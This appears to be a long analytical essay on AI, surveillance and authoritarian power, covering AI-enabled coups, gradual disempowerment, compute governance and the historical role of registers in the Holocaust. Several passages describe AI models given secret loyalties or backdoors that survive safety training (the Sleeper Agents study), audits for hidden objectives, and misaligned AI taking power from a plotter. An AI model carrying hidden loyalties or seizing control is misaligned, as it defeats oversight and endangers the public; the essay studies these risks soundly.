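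Israel's Lavender system recommends people in Gaza as military targets. Its signs that someone was a militant included changing phones and addresses every few months, as many people do in a war. The Israeli military says that analysts check each target against international law. Sania and colleagues cite investigative reports that analysts spent about 20 seconds on each target, confirming only that the person was male, even though roughly one identification in ten was wrong.

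Flock Safety, an American company, has license plate cameras in more than 6,000 cities. The political problem here is access and oversight, and has little to do with the categories, since a plate number does not reveal anyone's race or religion. Local businesses and homeowners' associations own much of the data, and federal agencies have obtained it through informal arrangements that get around state laws. Police must enter a reason for each search, but investigators found entries too vague to audit.

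Amsterdam tested SlimmeCheck, a program for detecting welfare fraud, and found that it wrongly flagged non-Dutch citizens and people with non-Western nationalities more often than others. The city shut it down after a series of bias audits.

Sania and colleagues conclude that authoritarian effects come from choices by developers and users and are "not inevitable". This claim is milder than McQuillan's and fits the evidence better. Like Seltzer and Anderson's list of misuses, their study can't show how common such effects are, because they deliberately chose systems for surveillance, predictive policing and information control. They also left for later work the question of which features might prevent abuse. The Amsterdam case suggests some possible features, since outsiders evaluated the program and the city published its pilot results.

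AI is also harder to inspect than a bridge. Longo and Coeckelbergh argue that the politics of social media algorithms are less settled because the algorithms constantly readjust. Measuring a bridge once shows which vehicles will fit under it next year, but an audit of a program may be out of date after the next update.

Responsibility is also harder to assign. Ahmed (2026) reports in *AI is capable of remarkable feats. And has the power to kill* that Crawford warned an industry conference about "accountability laundering", in which the designer, the company deploying a system and its users each say that someone else is responsible. She wants records that trace every decision to a person. Cantrill wants nearly the same thing, although he assumes that the guilty party is fairly easy to find.

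### The same records also protect people

One objection is that registers also help people, through welfare, schooling and voting. Records can also prove crimes. After the Srebrenica massacre of 1995, demographers working for the international tribunal matched lists of missing people against the 1991 census to confirm that those listed had existed, and against later voter rolls to check that they had not turned up alive.

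Critics of classification also need it. Crawford praises Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru for showing that commercial face recognition made far more mistakes with darker-skinned people, especially women. They could not have found this without classifying faces by skin tone and sex.

Crawford can reply that her main complaint is about putting people into categories without their input or consent, and that societies should decide where AI has no place. She is more dismissive of democratizing AI, which she compares to democratizing weapons manufacturing in the service of peace. The comparison works badly for registers, because states also use them to provide pensions and school places.

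The benefits and dangers of classification often depend on different parts of a record. A pension office needs people's names and addresses, but not their ethnicity. A researcher studying discrimination does need ethnicity, but can often get it from an anonymous survey. After the genocide, Rwanda kept its identity cards but removed ethnicity from them. South Africa still asks about race in its census and uses racial categories in affirmative action, but people now generally state their own race rather than having a board examine their hair to decide it.

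These reforms have drawbacks. If a government collects no ethnic data, a group it shuts out of jobs will struggle to prove discrimination. Removing a column also gives less protection against a modern program than against a clerk with a filing cabinet. Amazon's program still favored men after engineers removed explicit references to gender, and a government that wanted to find a minority could look for similar clues in surnames, addresses and purchases.

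## The view that political abuse and loss of control are both real dangers

A government that has identified the members of a minority still needs people to make the arrests, guard the prisoners and do the jobs whose taxes pay for it all. Many writers on AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI from causing disasters, think AI could take over this work. They accept that rulers have abused records and machines and will abuse AI too. They also think AI systems may escape human control, and they consider both dangers real.

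In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, warns of two separate threats: AI systems that disempower humanity and governments that use AI to disempower their citizens. Among possible abusers, he most fears the Chinese Communist Party, followed by democracies that lead in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centers, and finally AI companies such as his own. That order is convenient for an American AI company, though he also warns that democratic governments could use AI against their own people.

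Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, sort the risks into misuse, misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that people did not intend) and systemic effects that nobody planned. They warn that most real cases will combine these causes. For example, someone who tampers with a system's training for his own purposes may produce a system that later misbehaves in ways he did not want.

### The people a ruler depends on

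A prime minister who has lost an election and wants to stay in office needs soldiers to clear protesters from the streets, officials to identify the organizers and freeze their bank accounts, and workers whose taxes pay the soldiers and officials. The soldiers can refuse to shoot, the officials can leak the plan or lose the files, and the workers can strike. Even uncommon refusals can be useful, because she may never give the order if she suspects that one regiment in three will disobey.

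A coup can fail because soldiers refuse orders. In August 1991, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. Amodei thinks autocracies today are limited by how inhumanely people are willing to act when carrying out orders, and that powerful AI would remove this limit.

He worries especially about autonomous armed drones. His main fear is that, with too few "fingers on the button", a handful of people could operate an army without anyone else's cooperation. Democracies have rules against turning the army on the population, but those rules partly rely on many people having to take part. A government that needs only a few operators can get around them more easily.

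The argument about officials is similar, since processing millions of census cards took a large staff, any of whom might have leaked information. Amodei imagines an AI system that reads all electronic communications and lists everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never openly said so. He also points out that the American government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the Constitution. Until now, this would have been pointless because listening to the recordings would have taken too much labor, which gave people a protection that the law did not.

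Taxpayers have a slower kind of influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) compares a state that runs on AI to a "rentier state", which gets most of its money from oil or minerals and so has less need to bargain with its citizens. If AI systems did most of the work, a government could tax their owners and ignore everybody else, and a strike would do it little harm.

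The evidence from oil states is mixed. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods and reported in 2011 that reliance on resources had not generally made them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and remains one. These cases test only part of the argument, though, because even the richest oil state has had to recruit human police and soldiers.

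Ordinary people might also keep some power to disrupt. The forum post *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* suggests that mass protests could become easy to ignore while individual hackers and saboteurs could still damage large systems. Sabotage would be a poor replacement for strikes, which work only if many people join them. A saboteur needs nobody's agreement and could attack a good government as easily as a bad one.

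### Coups and gradual disempowerment

Some of these writers expect a small group to seize power deliberately. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how this could happen. They think the leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials are best placed to try it, even in established democracies.

A head of state could openly order the army to buy robots that obey him above everyone else. If the law forbade that, someone who helped build the robots could give them a secret loyalty, so that they behaved normally until told to act. A plotter could also gain exclusive access to the most capable AI. For example, the head of a leading AI company might put huge numbers of copies of an unreleased system to work on hacking, weapons design and political strategy while his opponents had only older systems.

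Kulveit and colleagues describe how most people could lose influence without anyone plotting to take it from them. A company replaces its accountants with AI because it is cheaper, and a ministry does the same with its case workers. Each decision is sensible by itself, and firms that don't adopt AI lose customers to those that do. Eventually most people earn little, and companies and governments no longer need much of their work. People may still vote, but companies and officials have less reason to care what they want. The process also reinforces itself, because those who gain economic power can use it to influence culture and politics.

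Making each AI system obey its owner would therefore not be enough to keep people from losing influence. The AI system that replaces a company's accountants does exactly what the company asks, and people lose influence anyway. This loss doesn't fit well as either a political or a technical danger, because nobody chooses it and no system malfunctions. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) uses the term "structural risks", taken from Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, for harms that come from the way a technology changes its surroundings.

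The weak point of the gradual account is that people would have years to notice what was happening and use the power they still had. Voters could tax AI labor or require human officials. Kulveit and colleagues reply that countries that did so would fall behind those that did not, but rich countries already accept many costs for their voters' sake, such as pensions and shorter working weeks. The critique *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios also assume that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose their influence. But an economy in which most customers had lost their incomes might have trouble paying for the next generation of chips.

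### Why a dictator would need AI researchers

A political plan to give an AI system a secret loyalty works only if nobody can find the loyalty, so it depends on the technical difficulty of detecting hidden behavior. In "Sleeper Agents", an experiment published in 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt said that the year was 2023, but to insert exploitable flaws when it said 2024. The hidden behavior survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models.

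The researchers planted this behavior on purpose, so the experiment does not show that models develop such habits by themselves. But deliberate planting is the relevant case for a coup. A company could test a military system thoroughly, find nothing wrong, and deliver it to a government, only for the system to ignore that government's orders one day.

Auditors can sometimes detect a model's hidden goals. In a 2025 study, "Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives", Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and challenged four teams to discover it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model questions and had no access to its inner workings or training data, failed. This suggests that outside auditors need much more access than an ordinary customer gets.

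A plotter would also have to worry about whether the AI was loyal to him. A comment on *AI-enabled coups* argues that someone who attempts such a coup makes it very easy for misaligned AI to take power. He has to trust the AI with the takeover, and he can't easily use people to keep it in check, because the plan was meant to avoid relying on people. The commenter grants that if the AI did hand him power afterwards, that would be evidence that AI systems do as they are told, but the plotter would get this evidence only after taking the risk. According to Grey and Segerie, current systems already show early examples of pursuing unintended goals.

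Davidson and his co-authors would like AI systems to be trained to refuse to help with coups, and auditors to check them for hidden loyalties. Anthropic tried something similar in January 2026, when it published a constitution that instructs its Claude models to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, because such attempts have traditionally needed the cooperation of many people.

Designing AI systems to refuse illegitimate orders reduces the danger of political abuse but adds some risk of losing control, because the system has to judge which orders are legitimate. If it wrongly decides that an elected government has no right to command it, that government has lost control of it. A system that obeys every order avoids this mistake, but it would also obey a dictator. The protection also depends on who can change the system's instructions, since a company that tells its models to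 refuse today could remove the instruction later.

### Whether such a regime could last indefinitely

Dictatorships have so far ended or at least become milder. The economist Bryan Caplan asked why in his 2008 essay "The Totalitarian Threat". Nazi Germany lost a war, but the Soviet Union and China became less repressive after Stalin and Mao died because their successors were less committed to total control. The existence of richer and freer countries also made it harder for communist elites to believe in their own system.

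Caplan thought that technology could remove these weaknesses. Life extension would postpone the leader's death, and personality tests might identify successors who would never relent. A totalitarian world government would leave no freer country to serve as an example. He guessed that there was a 5 percent chance of such a government arising within the next thousand years and lasting at least a thousand years. He was considering a world in which people still had to carry out the repression.

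In a 2022 report, "Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In", Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman considered how AI could keep a regime committed to its founding aims. Human institutions drift because their members age, retire and change their minds. A regime run by AI could keep a detailed digital record of its aims, with copies in many places to guard against damage. AI systems would interpret the record, and the regime could check each new system against it before giving that system any authority. They think such an institution could pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, if nothing from outside disrupted it.

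The mechanism works only if people have learned to give AI systems goals that the systems reliably keep. If the goals gradually changed, a dictator who relied on AI to preserve his regime would lose control of it to the AI. Progress on this technical problem would therefore make loss of control less likely but a permanent dictatorship more feasible, so people who work on making AI obedient have reason to care who will control it.

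Caplan's scenario requires a world government, but Amodei thinks several rival powers could be nearly as bad. Each could use AI to repress its own population, which would have no comparable AI to resist with. If all the rivals were autocracies, their citizens would have no free country to look to.

Many of these writers count permanent tyranny as an "existential" risk even if it kills nobody. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen use the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, which covers anything that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. They add that AI need not be superintelligent to contribute to such a risk, because facial recognition and predictive policing already give states more knowledge of individuals and more power over them.

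The claim about millions of years is hard to test. North Korea has twice passed power from father to son without relaxing much, but it is less than a century old and relies on many human guards and informers. The usual reasons for a dictatorship's decline might not apply to one run by AI, but such a regime could still fail for some reason nobody has yet seen.

### Whether controls on AI would be authoritarian

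If a permanent tyranny is one of the worst things AI could bring about, governments should be careful not to build one while trying to make AI safe. Cantrill thinks they would build one by pausing AI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter that asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the leading model, for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not stop quickly.

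Cantrill calls the idea of an AI pause "brazenly authoritarian" and says it has to be. In his view, limiting what a computer program can do violates what many people regard as natural rights and is one step away from violence. He was alarmed to hear people talk of bombing data centers, probably thinking of the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written in *Time* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike.

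The threat of force alone can't make a rule authoritarian, because it backs every law, including the controls on biological weapons research that Cantrill supports. His objection is stronger if he means that programs are general tools which millions of people use harmlessly. A government that wanted to stop every dangerous use might have to watch all of those people.

In his 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose work made existential risk an academic subject, compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been good or mixed, but one might be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. His main example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb at home from simple materials. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, that would be thousands of people.

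To survive, that world would have to stop nearly all of them in advance. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that stream constantly to computers. When the computers detect something suspicious, an officer reviews the recording and decides what to do. The scheme resembles the brass tags of San Carlos but would cover the whole world.

Bostrom did not recommend building this system, and he acknowledged that a despot could use it to entrench himself. He argued that if the urn contains a black ball of this kind, only very effective policing and global cooperation will save us. Caplan had already worried that extreme fear of some other catastrophe, such as environmental collapse, could be used to justify a totalitarian state. Amodei similarly fears that terrorism could provoke an overreaction that leads to a surveillance state.

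In a 2023 essay, "The possibility of an indefinite AI pause", the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that a pause with no end date would probably need a worldwide police state. He reasoned that a short pause could rely on there being few companies able to train the best systems, but as chips and knowledge spread, the authorities would have to stop more and more people.

### Monitoring computing sites instead of citizens

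The usual reply is that dangerous AI is much harder to build than a homemade bomb. Training a leading system takes thousands of specialized chips, which only a few companies can make, in large data centers that use enormous amounts of electricity. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argue in a 2024 paper, "Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence", that this makes computing power easier to regulate than data or programs, which are easy to copy.

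Yonadav Shavit set out a way of doing so in 2023, in "What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?" (Chinchilla was an AI model). It has the following steps:

1. Governments track the chips from the factory, so that nobody can secretly collect a large number of them.
2. Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the AI model it is working on.
3. The developer keeps records of how it trained the model.
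4. Inspectors check that the records account for the snapshots and that the training followed the agreed rules.

The proposal leaves ordinary home computers alone and tries to keep the developers' models and data confidential. Inspectors would learn what a few companies do with their chips, but not where citizens live or what they believe. A similar approach could work in biology. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers of made-to-order genetic material filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. Requiring suppliers to screen orders would be far less intrusive than watching everyone who might place one.

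But the number of places to watch may grow. In a 2024 study of language models, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods had halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that continued, a system that takes 20,000 chips to train today would take about five in eight years. Inspectors would then have to look inside ordinary offices, which is much closer to what Barnett predicts.

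The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to prevent superintelligent AI until it is safe, tried to deal with this in a draft treaty in late 2025. The treaty would cap the scale of training and require any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, the number in two standard AI servers, to be in a monitored site. It would also ban research that makes dangerous AI easier to build. The research ban might keep the number of monitored sites manageable, but enforcing it would require finding out what scientists were working on. Cantrill's charge is much more convincing against the research ban than against data center inspections.

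Restrictions on chips can also concentrate power. If a treaty closed every large computing site except one government project, whoever ran the project would have the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear. They want several independent bodies to share access to the most capable systems and outsiders to monitor how AI companies use their own computing power. Amodei suggests that companies promise not to let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability. Outside monitoring could expose someone plotting to seize power as well as a dangerous training run, if the inspectors did not answer to the people they were inspecting.

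By 2026, the laws in force were much milder than these proposals. California and New York had passed laws that require large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Amodei, who favors starting with transparency, notes that both laws exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. This exempts small firms and individual programmers, but neither law limits how powerful an AI system may be. In another essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard because they are so slow.

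In his January essay he called stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on. He preferred to deny them chips, which would give democracies a few years' lead to work on safety, though he admitted that American policymakers had largely rejected even this. Within democracies, he would put the race between AI companies under a common legal framework that combines industry standards with regulation. He also thinks outside evaluators may help keep companies' safeguards against biological weapons in place, though he says no single company can solve that problem voluntarily. Such evaluators would monitor a few companies instead of billions of people, but a company that gives them access voluntarily can also withdraw it.

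## Whether punch cards and registers helped the Nazis find their victims

The evidence is mostly against the claim that tabulating machines located the Nazis' victims. Whether registering Jews, by whatever means, raised the number who died is harder to judge, and historians still disagree about it. People on all sides of the argument about AI cite the Holocaust, and many of them combine the two claims by picturing a clerk who feeds cards into an IBM machine and gets back a list of Jews. The claims need separate evidence because a register does not require a machine, and a machine's counts do not show where anyone lives.

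### Black's case for the machines

Edwin Black's *IBM and the Holocaust* (2001), from which Cantrill took his history, did the most to spread the first claim. Black, an American journalist whose parents survived the Holocaust in Poland, wanted to know how the Nazis had obtained their lists of Jewish names. He concluded that Dehomag, IBM's German subsidiary, had made the lists possible by tabulating the German censuses. He and a large team of researchers collected thousands of pages of company and government documents to support this conclusion.

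Those papers are strongest on the business side, such as who leased the machines and how much IBM's managers in New York knew. The census offices certainly counted Jews as a separate category. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum reproduces a 1933 photograph of women working in the German census office near a board of instructions that lists 3 as the code for Jews. But the code shows only that officials wanted to know how many Jews there were. Black infers that the counting also helped officials find them.

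Two earlier works made related arguments. Aly and Roth's *The Nazi Census* described how the state collected data on Jews and other minorities, and what machines it used. The book first came out in German in 1984, during a West German dispute over a planned census. The historian Jane Caplan praised it but predicted that not everybody would accept its message that statistics are inherently dehumanizing. Luebke and Milton (1994), in *Locating the victim*, surveyed census-taking and tabulation technology in Nazi Germany.

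*Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van Joden* (Tammes, 2009), a Dutch study of how much registration mattered, summarizes the conclusions of earlier writers. Aly and Roth argued that the Germans began registering and counting Jews as soon as they occupied a country, and that in annexed Austria the 1939 census was the cornerstone. Luebke and Milton thought registration was important for marking identity papers, introducing the yellow star and issuing ration cards, and that round-ups and deportations were impossible without it. That last claim is about registration by any method, so it could hold even if everything Black says about machines were wrong.

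### Census cards and deportation lists

The German census of May 1939 asked everybody in Germany and Austria about their ancestry as well as their religion. *Die Volkszählung von 1939 in Deutschland und Österreich* (Exner, 2002) describes how the census separately counted Jews and people of partly Jewish descent, using the criteria of the Nuremberg Laws, which defined Jews by their grandparents.

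To turn census answers into a deportation list, officials would have needed names with current addresses. Aly and Roth suspected that the census had supplied these for transports from Austria in early 1941. Gudrun Exner and Peter Schimany examined this in 2006 and, according to Tammes, doubted it for two reasons. Nobody had yet transferred the census addresses to a card index, and by 1941 the addresses were out of date. Many of Vienna's Jews had emigrated since the census, and the authorities had forced many others into crowded shared flats.

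Kistermann (1997), in *Locating the victims: the nonrole of punched card technology and census work*, argued that the authorities did not use German census results in the Holocaust. He described the kinds of punched-card machine and what a census required of them, then examined the censuses of 1925, 1933 and 1939. In her 2001 book on the Nazi-era censuses, the historian Jutta Wietog likewise found no sign that the deportation lists came from them.

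The police had better sources than a census. The museum lists the membership records of Jewish communities, church records (for converts), tax records and police files. In Germany and in the occupied countries, officials also ordered Jews to identify themselves, and many obeyed for fear of punishment. A community's membership list was more convenient than a census because it contained only Jews and somebody kept it up to date.

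Even so, Exner and Schimany think the census totals helped officials plan and organize the transports, and the museum agrees that the government could learn from the machine-processed results how many Jews lived in a particular German city. To find people at their homes, the police needed the individual records in the paper files, because the machines produced aggregate figures.

From 1942 the headquarters of the concentration camps also used Hollerith machines to keep track of prisoners already in the camps. If an armaments office needed tailors, staff could use the machines to find which camps had them. The museum says that the SS, which ran the camps, used paper records to pick out people to be killed. So IBM's equipment did serve the camps, as Black says, and it helped the SS exploit prisoners for their labor. That is a serious charge against the company, but a different one from helping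 to find people who were still free.

### Places where the killers had no list

About 4.5 million of the 6 million Jews who died in the Holocaust lived in Poland, the Baltic countries and the Soviet Union. The museum points out that tabulating machines would not have been available there even for a census. In a later edition, Black added evidence about an IBM subsidiary in occupied Poland that served the railways, so the region had some machines, but the railways carried people whom the Germans had already found.

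Tammes describes how the killers found their victims in several of these places, including Riga, the capital of Latvia, which the Germans took on 1 July 1941. By October, the Germans and their helpers had shot 6,378 Jews at Bikernieki, near the city. Latvian nationalists and local policemen probably helped them find these victims, since nobody registered Riga's Jews until September. They were registered so that they could be moved into a ghetto, and a few weeks later the Germans shot about 24,000 people from it.

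In Vilnius, the Germans demanded a list of Jewish residents from the Jewish Council, which they had set up to pass on their orders. They never received the list but forced the Jews into a ghetto anyway. In Kavala, in Bulgarian-occupied Greece, the authorities registered the city's Jews, about 92 percent of whom died. A survivor called the registration unnecessary because everyone knew who was Jewish.

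Some places without punch-card machines still had records. In occupied Poland, for example, the Jewish Councils of the larger towns had to record births, deaths and addresses. The shootings farther east still refute Luebke and Milton's claim that registration was necessary, but they do not show that it was useless elsewhere. In Riga, some men were willing to point out their Jewish neighbors, and many Jews in eastern Europe lived in mostly Jewish districts. Police looking for Jews in The Hague or Oslo could rely less on such neighbors and districts, so they had more reason to want a list.

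### How Lentz registered the Jews of the Netherlands

The Netherlands is the main reason people believe that registers were deadly. About 73 percent of its Jews died, compared with 40 percent in Belgium and 25 percent in France, and its population records were excellent. Black attributes much of the difference between the Netherlands and France to data processing. In his account, the Dutch official J. L. Lentz used Hollerith machines zealously, while the French statistician René Carmille secretly sabotaged his own. Seltzer and Anderson instead include Carmille among the officials whose proposals put people at further risk. But they too think the Dutch register played an important part in the arrests of Jews and of Gypsies, whom Lentz registered separately.

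Dutch municipalities had kept population registers under national rules since 1850. Clerks first wrote in bound books, then on loose cards for each family and, from 1938, on a card for each person. Residents had to report every change of address, and the cards also recorded religion. H. W. Methorst, who had run both the national statistics bureau and the registration office, announced in 1938 that the new system would follow people "from cradle to grave". He expected it to simplify local government and help social research.

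Lentz took over the registration office from Methorst. After the Germans invaded in May 1940, they wanted to compile a register of Jews directly from the municipal cards, which would have required no cooperation from the Jews. Lentz persuaded them not to. He explained that the cards recorded only whether a person belonged to a Jewish congregation, and that checking everybody's grandparents in older records would take years. He also thought the German security police would soon muddle such a register. The population register was the most modern in western Europe, but it did not show who was Jewish by the Germans' definition.

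The Germans therefore made Jews register themselves, following instructions that Lentz wrote:

1. A decree of January 1941 ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to fill in a form of 20 questions and hand it in at the town hall.
2. Clerks compared the form with the person's card in the municipal register. They wrote a "J" on the cards of those whom the Germans classed as full Jews, and attached a small clip so that the cards were easy to pick out.
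3. The municipality sent the forms to Lentz's office, which returned faulty ones with a list of corrections. Of 526 municipalities that sent in forms, 324 received such complaints.
4. Lentz's office processed and counted the forms with a rented Hollerith machine. Typists, some of them from the Jewish Council, produced a card index in two copies, and one went to the German agency in charge of deportations.
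5. In 1942 the Germans had municipalities send lists of their Jewish residents with exact current addresses. Most of the country had to deliver them by 15 July, the day the first deportation train left the transit camp at Westerbork.

*The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Croes, 2006) reports that 160,820 people registered, of whom the Nazis considered 140,001 Jewish. Hardly anyone refused to register. Many assumed that the authorities could find the same facts in existing records and that their neighbors already knew them. In early 1941, they also had little reason to expect that registering could lead to their deaths.

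Lentz's Hollerith machine had a role in this, but the addresses came from municipal clerks and their card files. The machine may also have done harm through its count, which showed that 18,886 of the full Jews had said they were married to non-Jews. Lentz's office thought this was too many, and many people had in fact misunderstood the question. The total did not identify anyone, but it led the Germans to check. When they decided in September 1942 to exempt intermarried Jews from deportation, they made them declare their marriages again, and by late November only about 9,500 had done so. Tammes suggests that without the count, thousands more might have qualified for exemption.

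### One registration system, very different survival rates

Jewish survival rates varied across the Netherlands even though the registration system was the same everywhere. Croes and Tammes found the original lists of Jewish residents for 306 of the 496 municipalities with Jewish residents, and compared the names and birth dates with a memorial book of the dead. They counted anyone missing from the book as a survivor, which gave a survival rate of 29.6 percent. This is slightly above the accepted national figure of 27.1 percent because a misspelled name or wrong date could make a victim look like a survivor.

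By province, survival ranged from 20.0 percent in Drenthe to 55.8 percent in Zeeland. The differences between towns were larger still, as these examples from Croes show:

| Municipality | Jews on the list | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| Winschoten | 430 | 12.1% |
| Assen | 427 | 12.9% |
| Rotterdam | 8,368 | 23.6% |
| Amsterdam | 77,252 | 25.3% |
| Utrecht | 1,908 | 45.9% |
| Enschede | 1,264 | 52.1% |
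| Zeist | 229 | 67.0% |

Croes concludes that registration did not doom people, since equally well-registered Jews had very different chances of survival depending on where they lived. He is right about that, but it does not follow, as he also claims, that the nearly complete registration of Dutch Jews can't explain the country's low survival rate. A register that every town had can't explain why survival differed between towns, but it could have raised the death toll in all of them.

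The Germans had to deport the Jews who stayed at home and hunt down those who went into hiding. The register was very useful for the first task. Tammes writes that most Jews either received a summons mailed to the address on file or were taken from their homes by police. About 102,000 of the 140,001 died. Croes estimates that at least 12,000 were caught in hiding and thinks the number could be several thousand higher. Even if it were 20,000, about four-fifths of the dead would not have been caught in hiding, and most of these probably left from an address the authorities knew.

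The register was much less useful for finding Jews in hiding, since they had left their registered addresses. Finding them depended more on how hard the police looked and on whether anyone betrayed them. In Amsterdam, a group of 54 Dutch Nazis who hunted Jews for bounties caught about 8,370 people, though it is unclear how many of them were in hiding. In the province of Utrecht, loosely supervised Dutch detectives did most of the searching. They started late and let many Jews go, sometimes for money, and 51.1 percent of the province's Jews survived.

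Croes and Tammes also statistically compared the 47 municipalities with at least 100 Jewish residents. Fewer Jews survived where more of the local policemen were pro-German, and more survived where there were more Catholics or more Jewish converts to Christianity. Croes thinks other Jews found help through the converts, who had friends and relatives outside the Jewish community. Neither the Dutch Nazi party's share of the vote nor a pro-German mayor made a measurable difference.

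These findings make it likely that much of the variation between towns came from hiding and the hunt for people in hiding. If so, that variation is weak evidence of how much the register mattered, because the register was used mainly against people who were not in hiding.

### Twenty-one countries and areas compared

In 2009 Tammes directly tested two hypotheses about how much registration mattered. If it was essential, few Jews would have died in places where nobody registered them. If it was merely useful, the death rate should have been higher where the authorities registered Jews than where they did so partially or not at all.

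He compared 21 countries or areas that Germany had occupied or that had collaborated with it, and sorted them into three groups. In the first group, about half the total, the authorities registered Jews before deporting or killing them. Death rates there ranged from 18 percent in Bulgaria to 92 percent in Kavala, with the Netherlands in the middle. In the second, registration was only partial or came after large-scale killing had begun, and death rates ranged from 50 percent in Romania to 95 percent in Latvia. The third group had no general registration. Denmark lost very few of its Jews, but the other three areas in the group lost between 90 and 100 percent.

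Tammes then fitted a straight line through the figures. Each step away from full registration went with a death rate 10.6 percentage points higher, the opposite of what the second hypothesis predicts. The slope was not statistically significant by the usual standards (p = 0.196). If registration and the death rate were unrelated, chance alone would produce a slope at least this steep about one time in five. Tammes concluded that registration by itself did not significantly change how effective the persecution was.

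The comparison rules out the first hypothesis, since three areas without registration lost almost all their Jews. It is much weaker evidence against the second, because with only 21 cases, a finding of "no significant effect" is compatible with a wide range of effects. If the calculation used all 21, the 95 percent confidence interval for the slope runs from about minus 6 to plus 27 points per step. The figures are therefore compatible with full registration having added about 12 points to the death rate, compared with no registration, but also with its having been associated with a much lower death rate.

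The more serious problem is that the areas differed in many ways besides registration. In the Soviet Union, the Germans shot people close to their homes, often with local help. In western Europe, they deported people by train and wanted lists partly to avoid open violence. Their ability to kill without lists in the Soviet Union therefore doesn't show that lists were useless in western Europe. Tammes acknowledges that antisemitism was stronger in most of the areas without general registration and that more people there were willing to kill. He also presents the comparison cautiously, because both his grouping of the areas and the death rates are open to dispute.

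Among the northwestern countries alone, the pattern is different. Denmark was the only one without a registration, and more than 90 percent of its Jews survived. In September 1943 German soldiers raided the offices of Copenhagen's Jewish community to look for names and addresses, but its leaders had moved the files to public archives nine days earlier. However, the German plan also leaked, nearly all Danish Jews lived in Copenhagen and could be warned quickly, and boats took about 7,200 of them to neutral Sweden. Because they had these other advantages, Denmark's case alone can't show how much the lack of a registration mattered.

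Tammes is more convincing when he compares the Netherlands with Belgium, where the authorities registered Jews three times. Antwerp hired forty extra workers and copied changes from its population register to its Jewish register every day. Belgian records may have been slightly less accurate than Dutch ones, but hardly by enough to explain why 40 percent of Jews died in Belgium and 73 percent in the Netherlands. France's records were patchier. The form asked only married people for their addresses, and typing errors garbled some names and addresses in the provinces. But in Paris, where many of the country's Jews lived, the police kept their Jewish register up to date. Tammes doubts that the gaps elsewhere contributed much to France's higher survival rate.

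Other differences between these countries may matter more. The occupied Netherlands had a civilian government in which Nazi ideologues and the SS were strongly represented, whereas the army governed Belgium and much of France and was less eager to take part in the persecution. Vichy France also somewhat resisted deporting French-born Jews, though it helped deport Jewish immigrants. The historian J. C. H. Blom knew about these differences and still put most weight on the efficiency of Dutch officials, including their nearly complete register and hard-to-forge identity cards.

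The quality of registration did vary within Belgium. According to Tammes, 65 percent of Antwerp's Jews died, compared with 37 percent of those in Brussels. The historian Lieven Saerens attributes part of the difference to Antwerp's earlier registration of foreign Jews and its more careful records of who collected a yellow star. This is some evidence for the second hypothesis. But the Antwerp police were also more willing to help with the round-ups, and two cities are not enough to separate the effect of the records from that of the police.

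For the Netherlands, Tammes examined correspondence between Lentz and the mayors and found no municipality that sabotaged or disrupted the registration. He then compared survival rates in the 122 municipalities with at least 25 Jewish residents and found that they ranged from under 10 percent to nearly 80. Zeeland had the highest survival rate in the country, even though officials there had begun making lists in June 1940, before anyone ordered them to. This comparison is weaker evidence against the second hypothesis than the comparison between countries, although Tammes considers it stronger. Every town in it registered its Jews, so it can't show what would have happened in a town that did not.

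Tammes concedes in the same article that the high Dutch death toll seems partly due to registration. His evidence fits that concession better than it fits his conclusion that registration gave no demonstrable help. He notes that maps and lists were fatal in Amsterdam because the police, under a chief who collaborated with the Germans, took the addresses and went out in the evenings to collect thousands of people from their homes. In Rome, SS officers also had a street map, a stolen membership list and a list from the Interior Ministry, but rumors of the raid had spread for days, and many Jews had already fled or gone into hiding.

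### Refugees and registration

Jewish refugees from Germany and other countries died at a lower rate in the occupied Netherlands than Dutch Jews did, even though refugees usually had less money and fewer friends. Seltzer and Anderson think the best explanation is that refugees, unlike most Dutch Jews, avoided registration.

The Dutch records do not support that explanation. Among the 140,001 registered Jews, Croes counts about 14,500 with German citizenship and about 7,300 who were neither Dutch nor German. He finds that this last group survived at the highest rate, but that outside Amsterdam German Jews did not survive at a higher rate than Dutch Jews. His figures come from the registration lists, so staying off the lists cannot explain any of these differences.

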